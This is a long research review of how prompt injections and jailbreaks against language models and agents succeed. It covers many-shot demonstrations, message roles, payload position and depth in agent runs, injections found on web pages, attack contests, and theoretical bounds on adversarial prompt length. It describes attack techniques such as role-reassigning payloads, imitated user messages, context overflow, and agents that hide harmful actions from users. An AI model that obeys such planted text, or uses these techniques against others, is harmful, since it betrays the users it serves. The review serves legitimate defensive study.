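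If an application removes the model's real role markers from untrusted text, a planted demonstration also has to pass for a conversation without them. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama-3.1-8B before giving it their special training. With imitation markers and 48 shots, at most 1% of the responses to harmful requests were inappropriate, compared with 21% to 46% with the real markers. On insults, the imitation markers still worked 54% or 73% of the time, depending on the judge. Removing the real markers therefore protected strongly against the behaviour that safety training targets most directly, but much less against ordinary bad behaviour, which many injections aim for.

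That protection may not extend to stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model partly failed to understand the imitation markers. On Claude 2.0, Anil and colleagues found that translating the role labels or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" did not slow the attack's improvement as shots were added. These changes even seemed to make the attack more effective.

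In all of these tests, the demonstrations were in the user's message or in earlier turns of the conversation. A model might give less weight to the same examples in a retrieved document or a tool result. Many injections also succeed only if an agent takes a particular action, and none of the experiments measured whether demonstrations can cause an agent to do so.

Even if planted demonstrations work, they take far more text than a direct instruction. The longest prompts against Claude 2.0 had nearly 70,000 tokens, whereas a direct instruction with an optimised string can succeed with a few dozen. A limit on document length would therefore obstruct a many-shot injection much more than a direct one. Attackers might still use demonstrations against a model trained to ignore instructions in documents, because a list of examples need not contain any instruction. Researchers could test whether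 planted demonstrations work by putting different numbers of them in a document, asking an ordinary question about it, and comparing the answers with those for equally long documents containing harmless examples.

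## Experiments on message roles, tool results and steps in an agent's run

An agent's input grows as it works. The first call to the model contains the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with a tool call, such as a calendar search. The software runs the tool, adds the call and its result to the input, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of calling another tool. After k tool calls, the input is

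system prompt + tool descriptions + user request + (call 1 + result 1) + … + (call k + result k)

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *Readable Before Actionable* that outside text stays in the model's input across later calls. A payload in the first tool result is therefore still there when the model chooses its fifth action, unless the software removes old results.

Each new tool result is the last text the model reads before its next output, whether it is the first result or the fifth, so a payload that arrives later in the run is not necessarily closer to that output. A payload in a later step has more text before it, and the agent may stop before reaching it.

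### The same text in different message roles

In May 2025, Helia Estévez of the security company NCC Group published a direct test of message roles in the blog post *Where You Inject Matters*. (A 2026 study of agents by Guo and colleagues has the same main title.) She gave GPT-4o mini a question and some background text containing a payload that told the model to print a link carrying an encoded summary of the conversation. She ran the test 100 times in each of three roles. The attack succeeded 86% of the time in the system role (95% interval 78% to 91%), 92% in the assistant role (85% to 96%) and 52% in the user role (42% to 62%).

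Injections in the user role were clearly less successful than those in the system and assistant roles, but the difference between the latter two could be chance. Estévez attributes the pattern to training that gives message types different levels of authority. That would explain why injections worked better in the system role than in the user role, but it is less clear why they also worked well in the assistant role, which normally holds the model's own earlier replies. The test used one payload and one small model, so the ranking might differ for other attacks.

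Estévez recommends keeping untrusted text in the user role and suggests that AI companies add a separate role for data. She did not test the tool role, which many agents use for outside text. Vendors rank tool outputs below user messages, so payloads in the tool role might succeed less than 52% of the time.

Guo and colleagues found a similar contrast in a coding agent running GPT-5.4. An instruction to copy the system's account file succeeded every time when placed at the end of the user's request or in a tool description. It succeeded 17% of the time in a README file and at most 5% of the time in other project files. The model could hardly have distinguished the text added to the end of the request from the user's own words, so that weakness lies in any application that lets outside text into the user's message.

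The same problem affects the comparison in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), which ran 3,000 attacks on five models producing industrial documents such as safety summaries and customs forms. Payloads at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, against 57.0% for payloads at a random place in the source document. The end of the prompt had the higher success rate for all five kinds of payload, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Watson and colleagues suggest that recency explains it, but the payload's source changed along with its position. A correction inside a supplier's document looks more suspicious than the same correction at the end of a prompt, where it can look like an ordinary request from the user.

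The model affected success far more than the placement did. Average success ranged from 10.7% on Claude Sonnet to 89.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. These rates include some cases in which the model did not simply obey, because an automatic check only searched the output for telltale strings. In one run, Claude warned about a planted section but repeated its confidential reference number in the warning.

### Whether the agent reaches the payload

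An injection in a tool result can fail because the agent never fetches that result. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested this with GPT-4o mini on 20 tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a financial report. Each task had a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi ran each task once per step, with the payload at that step only. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action, such as sending an email, that included the attacker's chosen address or other target. The agent never took such an action when there was no payload.

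The ASR at a given step is the product of two probabilities:

ASR = P(agent reaches the payload) × P(agent obeys it, once reached)

| Tool step | Reached the payload | Obeyed, of those that reached it | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 | 0% |

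The fall in ASR from 60% to 20% is unlikely to be due to chance, and nearly all of it occurs because the agent read the payload less often at step two. If the agent had obeyed the payloads it read at step two as often as those it read at step one, the ASR would still have been only 23%. In one task, a user asked about the week's meetings, and the agent read the calendar and answered without looking up the contacts, which contained the payload.

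Of the 74 failures at steps two to five, Rashidi classifies 61 as runs that ended before reaching the payload. A few of these may instead be due to a software bug that kept the payload out of five combinations of task and step, which he also counts as not reached. The planned sequence did not include steps four and five, so the agent could reach them only by making extra calls. The zero success rates at those steps are therefore poor evidence about tasks that need five tools.

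#### Does a later payload also persuade less?

Obedience fell too, from 67% at step one to 29% at step three. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results establish what the task is about, which makes a later instruction seem irrelevant. But with so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. In one of the two successes at step three, the agent had called the third tool out of order, so the payload arrived earlier than planned.

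The agent resisted all five payloads it reached at steps four and five, which strengthens the trend a little. However, these runs involved unusual extra calls, and tasks that lead an agent to make more calls may differ in other ways. The results do not support the idea that the user's request loses influence as more text follows it. If it did, the agent should have obeyed payloads more often at later steps.

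#### Which results the task needs

File tasks were an exception to the overall decline. The attack succeeded on two of the four file tasks at step one and on three at step two. The agent usually had to find a file before reading it, so it usually needed the second result to finish. An attacker therefore gains most from controlling text that the task requires, even if the agent reads it later.

Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result, since 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. But the experiment tested every step equally often, and he points out that an attacker could target the second step of a file task instead. He also estimates that putting payloads in every tool result would succeed on 75% of the tasks, because an injection succeeded at one or more steps in 15 of the 20. He did not test this.

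Changing the payload's wording had a different effect from changing the step. At step one, a plain request succeeded on 25% of tasks, and a payload that assigned the model a new role succeeded on 75%. The agent reached the plain request in 90% of runs and the role payload in 95%. In the runs where it reached the payload, it obeyed the plain request 28% of the time and the role payload 79% of the time.

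#### Claude Haiku and turn limits

The attack failed against Claude Haiku 4.5 at every step. At step one, nine of the 20 runs called no tool, so the payload never reached the model. In the other 11, Haiku called a tool but did not follow the payload. Zero successes in 11 runs is compatible with a true obedience rate of up to about 26%, well below the 67% measured for GPT-4o mini. Those 11 runs are some evidence against Rashidi's warning that Haiku's ASR might rise towards GPT-4o mini's 60% if it had to use tools every time.

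Rashidi also tested whether a limit on the number of turns protects GPT-4o mini. At step one, the ASR was 60% with a limit of three or five turns and 65% with a limit of seven. Under all three limits, it was 20% at step two and 10% at step three. A diagram in the paper gives 10%, 65% and 65% for step one, but the detailed counts of 12, 12 and 13 successes, the abstract and the written analysis all contradict it, so the 10% is probably a mistake.

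The limit made little difference because most runs ended within three calls. A limit would block any payload beyond it, but it would also stop the agent from completing tasks that need later steps. Testing that trade-off would require longer tasks than Rashidi used.

### Location on a web page and within a tool result

Whether the agent sees the injected text also complicates studies that compare places on a website. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on a copy of LinkedIn. The user asked the agent to check whether a job candidate could work in the EU, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. The table shows the combined attack success rates for three open-weight models, by whether the user told the agent to look in the profile's "About" section.

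| Location of the payload | User mentions "About" | User doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the feed | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's post in the feed | 7% | 9% |
| "About" section | 59% | 52% |
| Recommendations | 20% | 29% |

The exact percentages are doubtful. A breakdown by model seems to give counts out of 35 attacks. If so, the three models clicked in 82 of 105 runs when the user mentioned "About", which would be 78% instead of 59%. Either way, the "About" section has by far the highest rate.

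Both versions of the request sent the agent to the candidate's profile, so it was bound to look more closely there than at a random post. But exposure may not explain everything, because the agent had to click the candidate's name in the feed to reach the profile and probably saw his post on the way, yet payloads in that post rarely worked. The user also expected to find the answer in the "About" section, so a button promising access to the content would have seemed more relevant there. Korgul and colleagues do not report how often the agents read each payload, so it is unclear how much exposure and relevance each contributed.

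*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an older test environment for agents, put payloads only in the results of tools that the user's task required, which made the agent likely to read them. GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 48% of cases overall. That figure is closer to the rate at which an agent obeys payloads it has read than to the success rate an attacker could expect from planting text in places the agent might never visit.

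Payloads near the end of a tool result worked best, with average success of up to 70%. Debenedetti and colleagues defined position as M/N, where M is the token at which the payload ends and N is the total number of tokens in the result. This measure also depends on how much of the result the payload fills. A 100-token payload in a 120-token result has a position of at least 0.83, even if it comes first. GPT-4o was most vulnerable in the Slack tasks, with an ASR of 92%, and attackers controlled much of the tool output there. Some of the advantage of late placement may therefore come from payloads that filled most of a short result.

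Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by placing the same payload at the start, middle and end of each text. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 39.5% of the time at the start, 40.1% in the middle and 51.2% at the end, so the end still had an advantage. On GPT-5.4 in coding tasks, the rates were 12.6%, 11.1% and 13.0%, so position had almost no effect.

### Stronger agents and longer runs

Guo and colleagues also calculated success only over runs in which the payload appeared in the text the agent had retrieved, so runs in which the agent never received the payload did not count as failures. Their 30 tasks were longer than most earlier ones, and many combined several existing tasks into one request.

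After reading the payload, GPT-5.4 followed it 2.6 times as often, on average, when it was in a README or to-do file as when it was in a code or data file. READMEs and to-do files normally contain instructions, which may make a planted one more believable. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened these two files in fewer than 5% of its runs, compared with 77% to 88% for code and data files. A README would therefore be a poor place to attack Gemini, even if the model followed every instruction it read there.

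To test whether order matters, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read the four sources of information for one office task in all 24 possible orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the affected source first, 3.5% when second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when last. The intervals overlap, and the rate does not decline steadily as it did in Rashidi's results. This supports the view that Rashidi's decline came mainly from runs that ended early. But the attack rarely succeeded in any position, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

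The agent did obey payloads less often in longer jobs. On coding jobs with a single task, payloads that GPT-5.4 had read succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 12.2% on jobs that combined two or three tasks and 10.7% on jobs with four or five. The drop can't be explained by the agent finishing before it reached a payload, because only payloads it had read were counted. The longer jobs also had longer and more detailed requests, which may have kept the agent focused on the user's goals. A lower rate per payload doesn't necessarily make a long run safer, because the agent reads more outside text and may encounter more payloads.

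The length of the file around the payload had no clear effect on injection success. Across 15 files, injections in longer files succeeded slightly less often, but the correlation (−0.34) could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

#### From reading to acting

In most failed attacks, the model ignored the payload rather than refusing it. Among payloads that GPT-5.4 read but did not carry out, it ignored 66.8% and openly rejected 33.2%. GPT-4o ignored 81.3%, rejected only 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out the remaining 18.0%. An attack therefore succeeds only if the model both attempts the action and completes it. Debenedetti and colleagues also saw GPT-4o attempt an attack without completing it. The attack required booking a hotel and emailing the user's personal details, and it never fully succeeded because GPT-4o often did only one of the two.

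Yu and colleagues could usually tell from the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B whether a command was an authorised instruction or merely data. Altering the part of that activity linked to this distinction in layers 8 to 16 never changed whether the model chose a weather tool or a calculator, but altering it in layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of choices. This is some evidence that a model can represent the difference between instructions and data before that difference has much influence on its actions. The choices were simple, so the same layers may not matter in a real attack.

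In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the strongest agents rarely obeyed the standard payload, regardless of where it appeared. The success rate in each of the three task groups was at most 0.6% on GPT-5.6 and 2.6% on Claude Opus 5. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 67.0% for coding, 65.3% for office work and 19.3% for general tool use.

Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write attacks against GPT-4o, then tested its attacks on GPT-5.4 without further training. The attacks succeeded in 33.3% of 30 test cases (95% interval 19% to 51%), while three standard payloads in the same places never did. The example they published arrives in a tool result but imitates a new message from the user, a more trusted role, and repeats the user's real tasks around the attacker's request.

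## Evidence from public contests, the open web and developers' own reports

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the injected text and its position. On the open web and in public contests, other people make those choices, so the evidence shows what they prefer. It is weaker evidence of how length or position affects success, because the text, position and target usually all change from one case to the next.

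### Injections on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning the internet. In all, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. About eight in every million Common Crawl pages contained an injection.

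The search could find only injections that used these phrases. It would miss a polite request, or a list of demonstrations with no instruction. The search method therefore partly explains the finding that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task.

Khodayari and colleagues then grouped injections that shared most of their words. This gave 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the injections. Some templates are common only because one site repeats them. Five of the ten templates with the most pages appeared on just one or two hosts each, but together they account for 4,274 injections, more than a quarter of the total.

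The study doesn't report success by length, but the common templates are short. The ten most common range from about five words to fewer than 40, not counting the words that fill their variable slots. No practical limit on page length would exclude them. Most pages didn't repeat injections either, since 83% had only one.

#### What "early placement" means here

Khodayari and colleagues report that about 53% of the injections appear in headers or early HTML, where a program would read them first. Nearly all of these are in HTTP response headers, which a server sends before the page itself. Headers contain 7,887 injections, or 51.3% of the total. The 53% figure probably also includes the 221 injections in page titles and metadata, which bring the share to 52.7%.

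The share of injections found in headers also varies by data source, from about 45% in Common Crawl to about 75% in Censys and Shodan.

This preference for early placement does not necessarily conflict with the several document experiments in which an injection worked best at the end. Those experiments moved an instruction around within text that the model always read. A header is a separate channel that reaches the model only if the application passes on the server's raw response, and a program that extracts the page's text drops it. The popularity of headers is therefore weak evidence about whether the top of a document is a better place for an injection than the bottom.

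The closest equivalent to the document experiments is a small group of 236 injections that human visitors could see. Of these, 69% were at the top left of the page, and hardly any were in sidebars or footers. But they came from only 34 hosts, so a few site designs could account for the pattern.

#### Truncation, copying or convenience

People who write injections might put them early because they expect applications to cut off long pages. They might also copy both the text and its position from someone else, or use whichever field is easiest to fill.

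One template, a request to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, and a header named X-LLM appeared on 1,017. The near match suggests that copying or shared software spread the same text in the same header to about a thousand sites.

Convenience probably matters too. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl, and they can add the same header to many pages at once. The rest came from people who post job listings or comments, and they can't change a site's headers. Headers also hide the text from visitors, and about 87% of all injections were invisible to a person viewing the page.

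The crawl records what people posted and where, but not why. They may have placed injections early because they feared truncation, although that would be little reason to use a header that any text extractor discards. If truncation were the reason, authors should place injections earlier on long pages than on short ones, and the study doesn't make that comparison.

#### How often the web injections work

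Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a distinct injection. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

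The three smallest models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other model groups. The study's conclusion gives 0.2% to 1.1% as the range for larger models, but its detailed results give these figures as averages over all 13 models.

Many runs on HTML and raw responses failed because the input was longer than the model's context window. Leaving out the failed runs raises the injection success rate for HTML only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so they explain little of the gap between HTML and plain text. Length may not explain the gap either, because snapshots are much shorter than HTML, yet the models followed injections equally rarely in both.

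Khodayari and colleagues think that markup helps a model notice that an instruction is hidden, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like ordinary content. Another possibility is that some injections never reached the models, as happened with agents that stopped before reading the payload. An injection in a header appears only in the raw response, and a snapshot may leave out hidden text. The study doesn't report how many of the 100 injections remained in each form, so the rate among those the models read could be higher.

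These rates are also low because most people who write such text are not trying to take over an agent. The largest group of injections, 8,894, is meant to disrupt automated readers, for example by asking for random numbers, and only 13 are meant to extract secrets. People also seem to leave the text alone once they have posted it. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection then. A site owner rarely learns whether the text worked, and so has little reason to improve its wording or position.

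### A contest that penalised length

Contest entrants do see whether an attack works, and they can try again. In 2023, one contest also gave them a reason to keep attacks short. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, describe how more than 2,800 people tried to make three models of the time print a set phrase or reveal a secret key. The attacks were direct injections into ten prompt templates. The organisers had noticed that successful prompts were often very long, and that others had proposed length limits as a defence. They therefore deducted points for every token:

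score = m × d × (10,000 − number of tokens)

Here d is the difficulty of the level, from 1 to 10, and m is 2 for attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 for the other two models. (The paper prints the formula with 100,000, but its worked example and the leaderboard scores fit 10,000.)

The penalty was mild. Cutting an attack from 500 tokens to 100 raised its score by only about 4%, so length mattered mainly between teams that had solved the same levels. Those teams still shortened their attacks a lot. Early in the contest, the eventual runner-up and the team then in the lead used between 7 and 42 tokens on each of the first eight levels. The runner-up's first set of attacks against FlanT5-XXL, the weakest of the three models, used 3 to 12 tokens on those levels.

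The ninth level was harder because it banned several letters and put a backslash before every character the entrant typed. The winning team's first solution had more than 4,000 tokens, and its final one had 227. The runner-up's solution had 4,041. Under the scoring formula, the gap between 227 and 4,041 tokens was worth 68,652 points. The runner-up reported having the shortest GPT-3.5 attacks on every other level, so it probably lost first place because of the ninth.

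Those thousands of extra tokens worked by limiting the model's output, not by making the prompt more persuasive. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to add unwanted words after the target phrase, which spoiled the attack. Filling most of its 4,097-token context window left no room for them. Schulhoff and colleagues call this context overflow. An input cap would have stopped it, and so would reserving space for the model's answer, which the runner-up says the organisers forgot to do for this model. But the 227-token solution would have fit under most caps.

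The templates put the entrant's text at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, but each also set a different task, so the results can't isolate the effect of position. The success rate depends heavily on which attempts one counts. In the dataset of formal submissions, 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts worked, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 that people tried on the practice page.

### Two emails or ten

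A later contest came closer to testing the effect of surrounding text. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge, run largely by Microsoft researchers, in which 839 people tried to write emails that would make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. The levels differed in how many emails the assistant read and where the attacker's email appeared among them. The last three columns of the table show the average number of submissions a team made before its first success in the main phase, against three detection methods. One of them, TaskTracker, checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task.

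| Level | Emails read | Attacker's email | Text classifier | TaskTracker | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Last | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| 2 | 10 | Middle | 49 | 129 | 225 |
| 3 | 10 | Ordered by relevance | 46 | 86 | 518 |
| 4 | 10 | Ordered by relevance | 55 | 165 | 535 |

Level 1 took the most attempts against all three detectors. It also had the lowest share of successful teams on GPT-4o mini, one of the two models in the contest. Level 1 should have been easier if the last position helps an attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that training a model to rank instructions by source works less well on longer inputs. But the number of emails and the position changed together, so either could have made the ten-email levels easier.

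The attempt counts are also a rough measure of difficulty. Teams often worked on one level first, then applied what they learned to others, so a team that began with level 1 would have made most of its mistakes there. The standard deviation is larger than the average in every cell of the table. The extra emails may also have weakened the detectors instead of the assistant. The judge's instructions allow for several emails joined together, and an attack may be harder to spot in a longer batch.

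The pattern was different for Phi-3, the other model, where the fewest teams succeeded at level 4. At that level, the attacker also had to get the assistant to find a figure in another email and send it. When the contest added spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, almost no attack on Phi-3 worked at the levels with ten emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not process so much altered text. If so, it may also have been useless to its user.

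Entrants earned more points for early solutions and hard levels, and length did not affect the score. Even so, the submitted emails ranged from a few tokens to several hundred. Entrants apparently saw little to gain from writing thousands of tokens, although a very long email might also have triggered the detectors.

Abdelnabi and colleagues don't break down success by payload length, but they released every submission with its level and outcome. Entrants sometimes tried the same email at several levels, so other researchers could compare how often identical text succeeded among two emails and among ten. The payload would be the same in both cases, but its position would still differ.

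### Rates from a contest with developers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates for 13 newer models in a contest. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the contest with several developers, and the paper's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

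The published results are broken down by model, type of agent and attack strategy, but not by payload length, amount of surrounding text or position. Each scenario had a single fixed injection point, so entrants could not choose where to place their text.

Two of the results by strategy have some bearing on length. Attacks that repeated their instructions succeeded in 3.5% of 2,297 attempts, close to the overall rate of 3.2%. This fits the paper-review experiments, in which repetition did not help, but it is weaker evidence because the average attempt combined about four strategies. Dziemian and colleagues also found a group of 19 similar successful attacks that began with harmless text, such as a job application, before the malicious command. Together, these attacks worked on nine models. Without a count of similar attacks that failed, it is impossible to tell whether the harmless text helped.

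#### What a developer's single rate leaves out

The 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is a rate per attempt. Entrants eventually succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, the success rates rose to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't measure the chance that an ordinary web page will take over an agent, because entrants could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and the organisers asked vendors to turn off any separate filters.

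Entrants also differ in skill. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. If several of them happened to prefer long payloads, long payloads would look effective even if length made no difference. Sorting the existing attempts by length would therefore not separate the effect of length from the skill of the author.

Developers could measure the effects of length and position more cleanly by rerunning the same attacks with more harmless text around them, or with the injection point moved. They already have the attacks, since Gray Swan gave each developer the data for its own models. They would also need to rerun every attack unchanged, because many attacks that succeeded once failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

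## What theory proves about the number of adversarial tokens

Experiments can't establish a minimum length for attacks, because a better search might find a shorter one. A theorem could show that an attack must exist at a certain length, or that none exists below a certain length. Researchers have proved results of both kinds, though mostly for simplified models or narrow classes of attack.

### Editing activations instead of text

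A language model turns each input token into a list of numbers, its activations, and processes these lists layer by layer. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, studied an attacker who can change the activations at the first a positions however they like. The attacker's goal was to make the model output an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence that the attacker could force about half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to a:

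t_max = κ × a

The multiplier κ was 24 for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and 128 for the 1.4-billion-parameter version, so editing a single position in the larger model could dictate about 128 output tokens. Fort measured this pattern in eight small models and supports it with a counting argument, but it is not a theorem.

Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits, or 15.6 bits for Pythia. The activations at one position consist of d numbers with p bits each, which for Pythia-70M makes 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. If the attacker must control χ bits of input for each bit of output, then

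κ = (d × p) / (χ × log₂ V)

If χ were 1, one position could control about 525 output tokens. The measured value of 24 implies that χ is about 22. Fort proposes that χ is similar across models, so κ grows with d. For the five Pythia models, χ stayed between 15 and 25. But Microsoft's Phi-1, which has the same d as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and almost the same vocabulary size, had a κ of only 43. Counting dimensions therefore gives a rough scale for the attack but doesn't predict how vulnerable a particular model is.

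The argument also explains why attacks through text are so much weaker than attacks on activations. An attacker who can only choose tokens controls 15.6 bits per position instead of 8,192. When Fort replaced tokens in Pythia-70M's input, he needed about eight of them to force each output token, which makes κ about 200 times lower than for activations. The bit counts predicted a drop of about 525 times, so the text attack was somewhat stronger than expected. Fort attributes this to the model having learned from tokens, not from arbitrary lists of numbers.

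Attacks can need fewer than eight input tokens per output token. Fort's search chose each token only once, in order, so a more thorough search might find shorter attacks, and a model trained to follow instructions can be asked to repeat a sentence. Counting gives a strict limit when the rest of the input is fixed and the model always picks its most likely token. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^a attack strings of length a, which can produce at most V^a different outputs. An attacker who wants to be able to force every possible output of t tokens therefore needs at least t attack tokens. But most attackers want one particular result, and this limit doesn't rule out getting it with a single token.

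Activation attacks matter mainly for systems that insert images or retrieved documents as lists of numbers instead of text. Even there, someone who supplies an image usually controls its pixels, not the numbers the system computes from them. Fort also tested how the distance between the attack and the output affects the attack, which is relevant to carrier text. On Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 random tokens between them made no visible difference. With about 2,000 tokens, one edited position still controlled about eight output tokens.

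### A length that is enough for an unwanted behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result about ordinary text. They describe a model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

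odds of P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Text that is typical of P₋ and unusual for P₊ therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of these odds. They score each sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good) and assume that the average score of P₋ is never above some negative number γ. Under these conditions, there is a prompt of

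(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε.

Suppose α is one in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the formula gives 4.9, or five sentences. The two-possibility account of many-shot attacks uses the same arithmetic, but the measured curves for those attacks follow a power law instead. Other precautions also make the required attack longer without preventing it. A protective prompt at the start raises the required length roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. Generating 1,000 responses and choosing the best-behaved one adds only log(1,000)/β, or about 1.4 sentences in this example.

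The theorem's conditions are stricter than Wolf and colleagues' summary, which says that it applies to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. Any distribution can be split into two components, but the theorem needs a split in which P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. A model that occasionally makes an offensive remark and then apologises may have no such component. If the difference between the components shrinks as the text grows, the required length may follow a different formula.

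The experiments only partly support these assumptions. Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the negative side of agreeableness and used it as a stand-in for P₋. When they gave the original chat model sentences written by this copy, its answers turned negative after about three sentences. They had estimated a similar length from how quickly the two models' predictions converged.

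To estimate β, however, they used the same original chat model as a stand-in for P₊, and it stayed clearly different from the copy as the prompt grew. One model can't both converge with the copy and stay different from it under the same conditions, so the two tests must have differed, perhaps in prompt format. The tests are therefore weak evidence that real models meet the theorem's central condition. The tested behaviours were also expressions of personality and opinion, which may be easier to bring out than a dangerous action.

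Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might in theory serve as a guardrail. Developers can't use their formula to set the limit, though, because it gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, not the minimum. A single well-chosen sentence may shift the odds far more than an average sentence from P₋ does.

### How far ten tokens can steer a model

Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies which states an input can steer a system into. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied it to prompts in *What's the Magic Word?*. For Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction for what follows the passage. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B.

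| Chosen next token | Reached with ten tokens or fewer |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | At least 97% on every model |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% on every model |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% on Falcon-7B |

The 97% is the least surprising figure, because the real next token is often one the model already considers likely. The 46% is closer to an attacker's situation, and it is a lower bound, since a better search might have reached more tokens. Among the tokens the search did reach, the number of added tokens needed had little to do with the chosen token's initial probability, and some of the least likely tokens needed four or fewer. So a behaviour's low initial probability may be a poor guide to how much text an attacker needs to bring it out.

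The experiment still differs greatly from an injection in a document. Ten added tokens made up between 24% and 56% of the input, and the model had to produce only one token, whereas a tool call requires many correct tokens in a row.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a minimum, but only for a single attention layer. Suppose someone wants the layer to produce a particular output. Let D be the size of the part of its output, before any tokens are added, that points in a direction other than the target. Then k added tokens cannot produce the target if

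D > k × c

so the attacker needs at least D/c tokens. The number c depends on the layer's weights, the size of the token vectors and the fixed text. Its denominator is a sum with one positive term for each token of fixed text. If everything else stays the same, more fixed text makes c smaller and raises the minimum. The theorem is thus a precise version of the idea that carrier text dilutes an attack.

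But the theorem doesn't give a usable minimum for a whole model. Because c also grows exponentially with the size of the weights and vectors, the proven minimum for a real layer could be less than one token. Real models also have many layers, and an attacker can use any internal output that leads to the intended text, not just one exact output.

### Training on short attacks to resist longer ones

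In adversarial training, a developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse them. Generating long attack strings takes a lot of computation, but training on short ones may be enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a model can resist adversarial suffixes with a length of order M after training on suffixes with a length of order √M.

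The proof concerns a much simpler system, a single layer of linear attention that learns to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M examples at the end and can shift each one by a limited distance. After training with M_train altered examples and testing with M_test, the error is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² × M_test² / M_train⁴)

where N is the number of clean examples and d is the number of values in each one. Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. If the attack becomes four times as long, M_test² rises 16-fold, and doubling M_train cancels the increase. The O notation leaves out constants, so the theorem does not mean that training on 20 tokens protects against 400. It also assumes that the attack is not much longer than the clean part of the prompt, which rules out the longest many-shot prompts.

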